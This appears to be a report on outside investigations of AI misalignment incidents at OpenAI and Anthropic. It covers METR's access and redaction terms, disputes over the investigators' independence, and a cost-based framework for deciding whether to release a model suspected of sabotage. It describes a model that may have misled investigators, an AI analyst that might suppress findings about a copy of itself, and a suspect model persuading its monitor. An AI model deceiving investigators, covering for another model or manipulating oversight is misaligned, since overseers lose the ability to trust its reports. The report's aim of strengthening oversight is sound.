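The word "important" leaves room for judgement. METR used similar statements in its *Frontier Risk Report* and acknowledges that deciding which redactions mattered was subjective. Companies had removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not always mention this. A report could avoid the problem by giving the number of redactions and the general subject of each, including those the investigators consider minor.

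An outsider who has read the text redacted from a public report can help readers judge how much it matters. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions in the public version.

A disclosure statement can be short. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in two short paragraphs of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

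### The dispute over the OpenAI inquiry

OpenAI had considerable influence over the Hugging Face inquiry. It set the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed the seven questions with them. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. It commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

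Some readers denied that the inquiry was independent because it covered a narrow period and set of questions, the investigators lacked access to the main model, and OpenAI had power over the text. They also argued that investigators who displeased the company might not get access to the next incident. One critic wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash, and argued that legislators should consider requiring it for serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily. The critic directed this criticism at OpenAI and praised the investigators' work.

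Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". They point out that OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back when the early data proved inadequate. They took no payment. They had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, so OpenAI could not hide the restrictions from readers.

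The published report contains a lot that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, including the investigators' warning that its model may have misled them. This suggests that OpenAI did not use its right to redact non-public information to remove everything embarrassing. But that right is very broad, because almost everything investigators learn inside a company is non-public. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI to use it with restraint.

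The critics' concern about future access is harder to answer, and METR partly concedes it. METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of its *Frontier Risk Report*, for example by leading it to let participants withdraw silently. METR is funded by donations and says it discloses conflicts of interest it cannot resolve. Those policies reduce its financial dependence on AI companies, but it still needs their permission to investigate them.

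OpenAI's influence weakens some findings more than others. A finding that embarrasses the company is more credible because it survived the company's review, but a reassuring finding gains no credibility from that review. A reassuring finding also applies only to the period and questions that the company agreed to. For instance, the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is little evidence of how they behaved in the days after 13 July.

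### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

The agreement Anthropic announced in September gives METR more freedom. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The inquiry is to last eight weeks at first, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

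METR had published no findings from this inquiry by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. Eight weeks from an agreement in September could easily run into November, so the lack of a report is not yet a sign of trouble.

Another project at Anthropic, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some idea of how much METR might be able to publish. Anthropic provided extensive internal data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that the models might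 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions limited what METR could say about how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms that Anthropic eventually offered. The table compares these terms with those of the two reviews.

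| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published 20 October | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Review of automated research, published 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly, but not veto findings |

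The October terms cover findings about incidents, but they may not apply to the inquiry agreed in September. If they do, METR could publish without Anthropic's approval, which would answer one of the main objections to the OpenAI inquiry.

Reuters notes that experts still question the independence of evaluators selected by the AI companies. Six METR employees have the new employee-level access to Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. In his experience, small teams find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The team's small size is therefore a reason for caution if METR finds no problems, but not a reason to dismiss any it does find.

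### Acting when sabotage remains possible

A company may never be able to rule out sabotage of the inquiry, but it still has to decide whether to put the suspect model back to work. It can start by comparing the costs of being wrong. Suppose that releasing a guilty model would do ten times as much damage as holding back an innocent one. If $p$ is the probability of hidden misconduct, release has the lower expected cost when

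$$10p<1-p,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.09$$

In the earlier example, a clean report from an honest analyst lowers the probability to 8%, so the company should release the model. If there is a 25% chance that the analyst suppresses what it finds, a clean report lowers the probability only to 15%, and the company should hold the model back. A second clean report from a copy of the analyst still leaves it at 11%, too high for release. If the second report came from an independent analyst instead, the probability would fall to 6%, and the company should release the model.

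The inputs are too uncertain for a company to apply this threshold mechanically, but the calculation can show whether more investigation is worthwhile. If every plausible estimate is above the threshold, the company can hold the model back without waiting for another analyst. If the estimates fall on both sides, it should run the check most likely to settle the question, such as a search by another developer's model or more reading by people.

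The company can also choose a limited release. It might use the model only for work where it could do little damage, with precautions that do not depend on the disputed finding. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation would have worked whether or not Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. A monitor that considers the model's reasons is less dependable for this purpose, because the model may persuade it.

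Before rejecting a clean report as possible sabotage, a decision-maker should have specific reasons to distrust the analyst, such as its being a copy of the suspect or having given false answers in tests where the truth would have hurt another model. If the mere possibility of sabotage were enough, no inquiry could clear a model, because nobody can prove that an analyst suppressed nothing. When there are no specific reasons for distrust and people's own sampling found nothing, the company can act on the report, starting with steps it can reverse.

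A company needs stronger evidence before taking steps it cannot reverse. Before letting the suspect model help train or test its successors, for example, the company should have evidence that does not depend on any one analyst's honesty. It should also keep the transcripts, the suspect model and the analyst's records. Anthropic could correct its July account because it could still search the transcripts and run the models again. Another company could plan for such corrections by setting a date for a different analyst to repeat the search.
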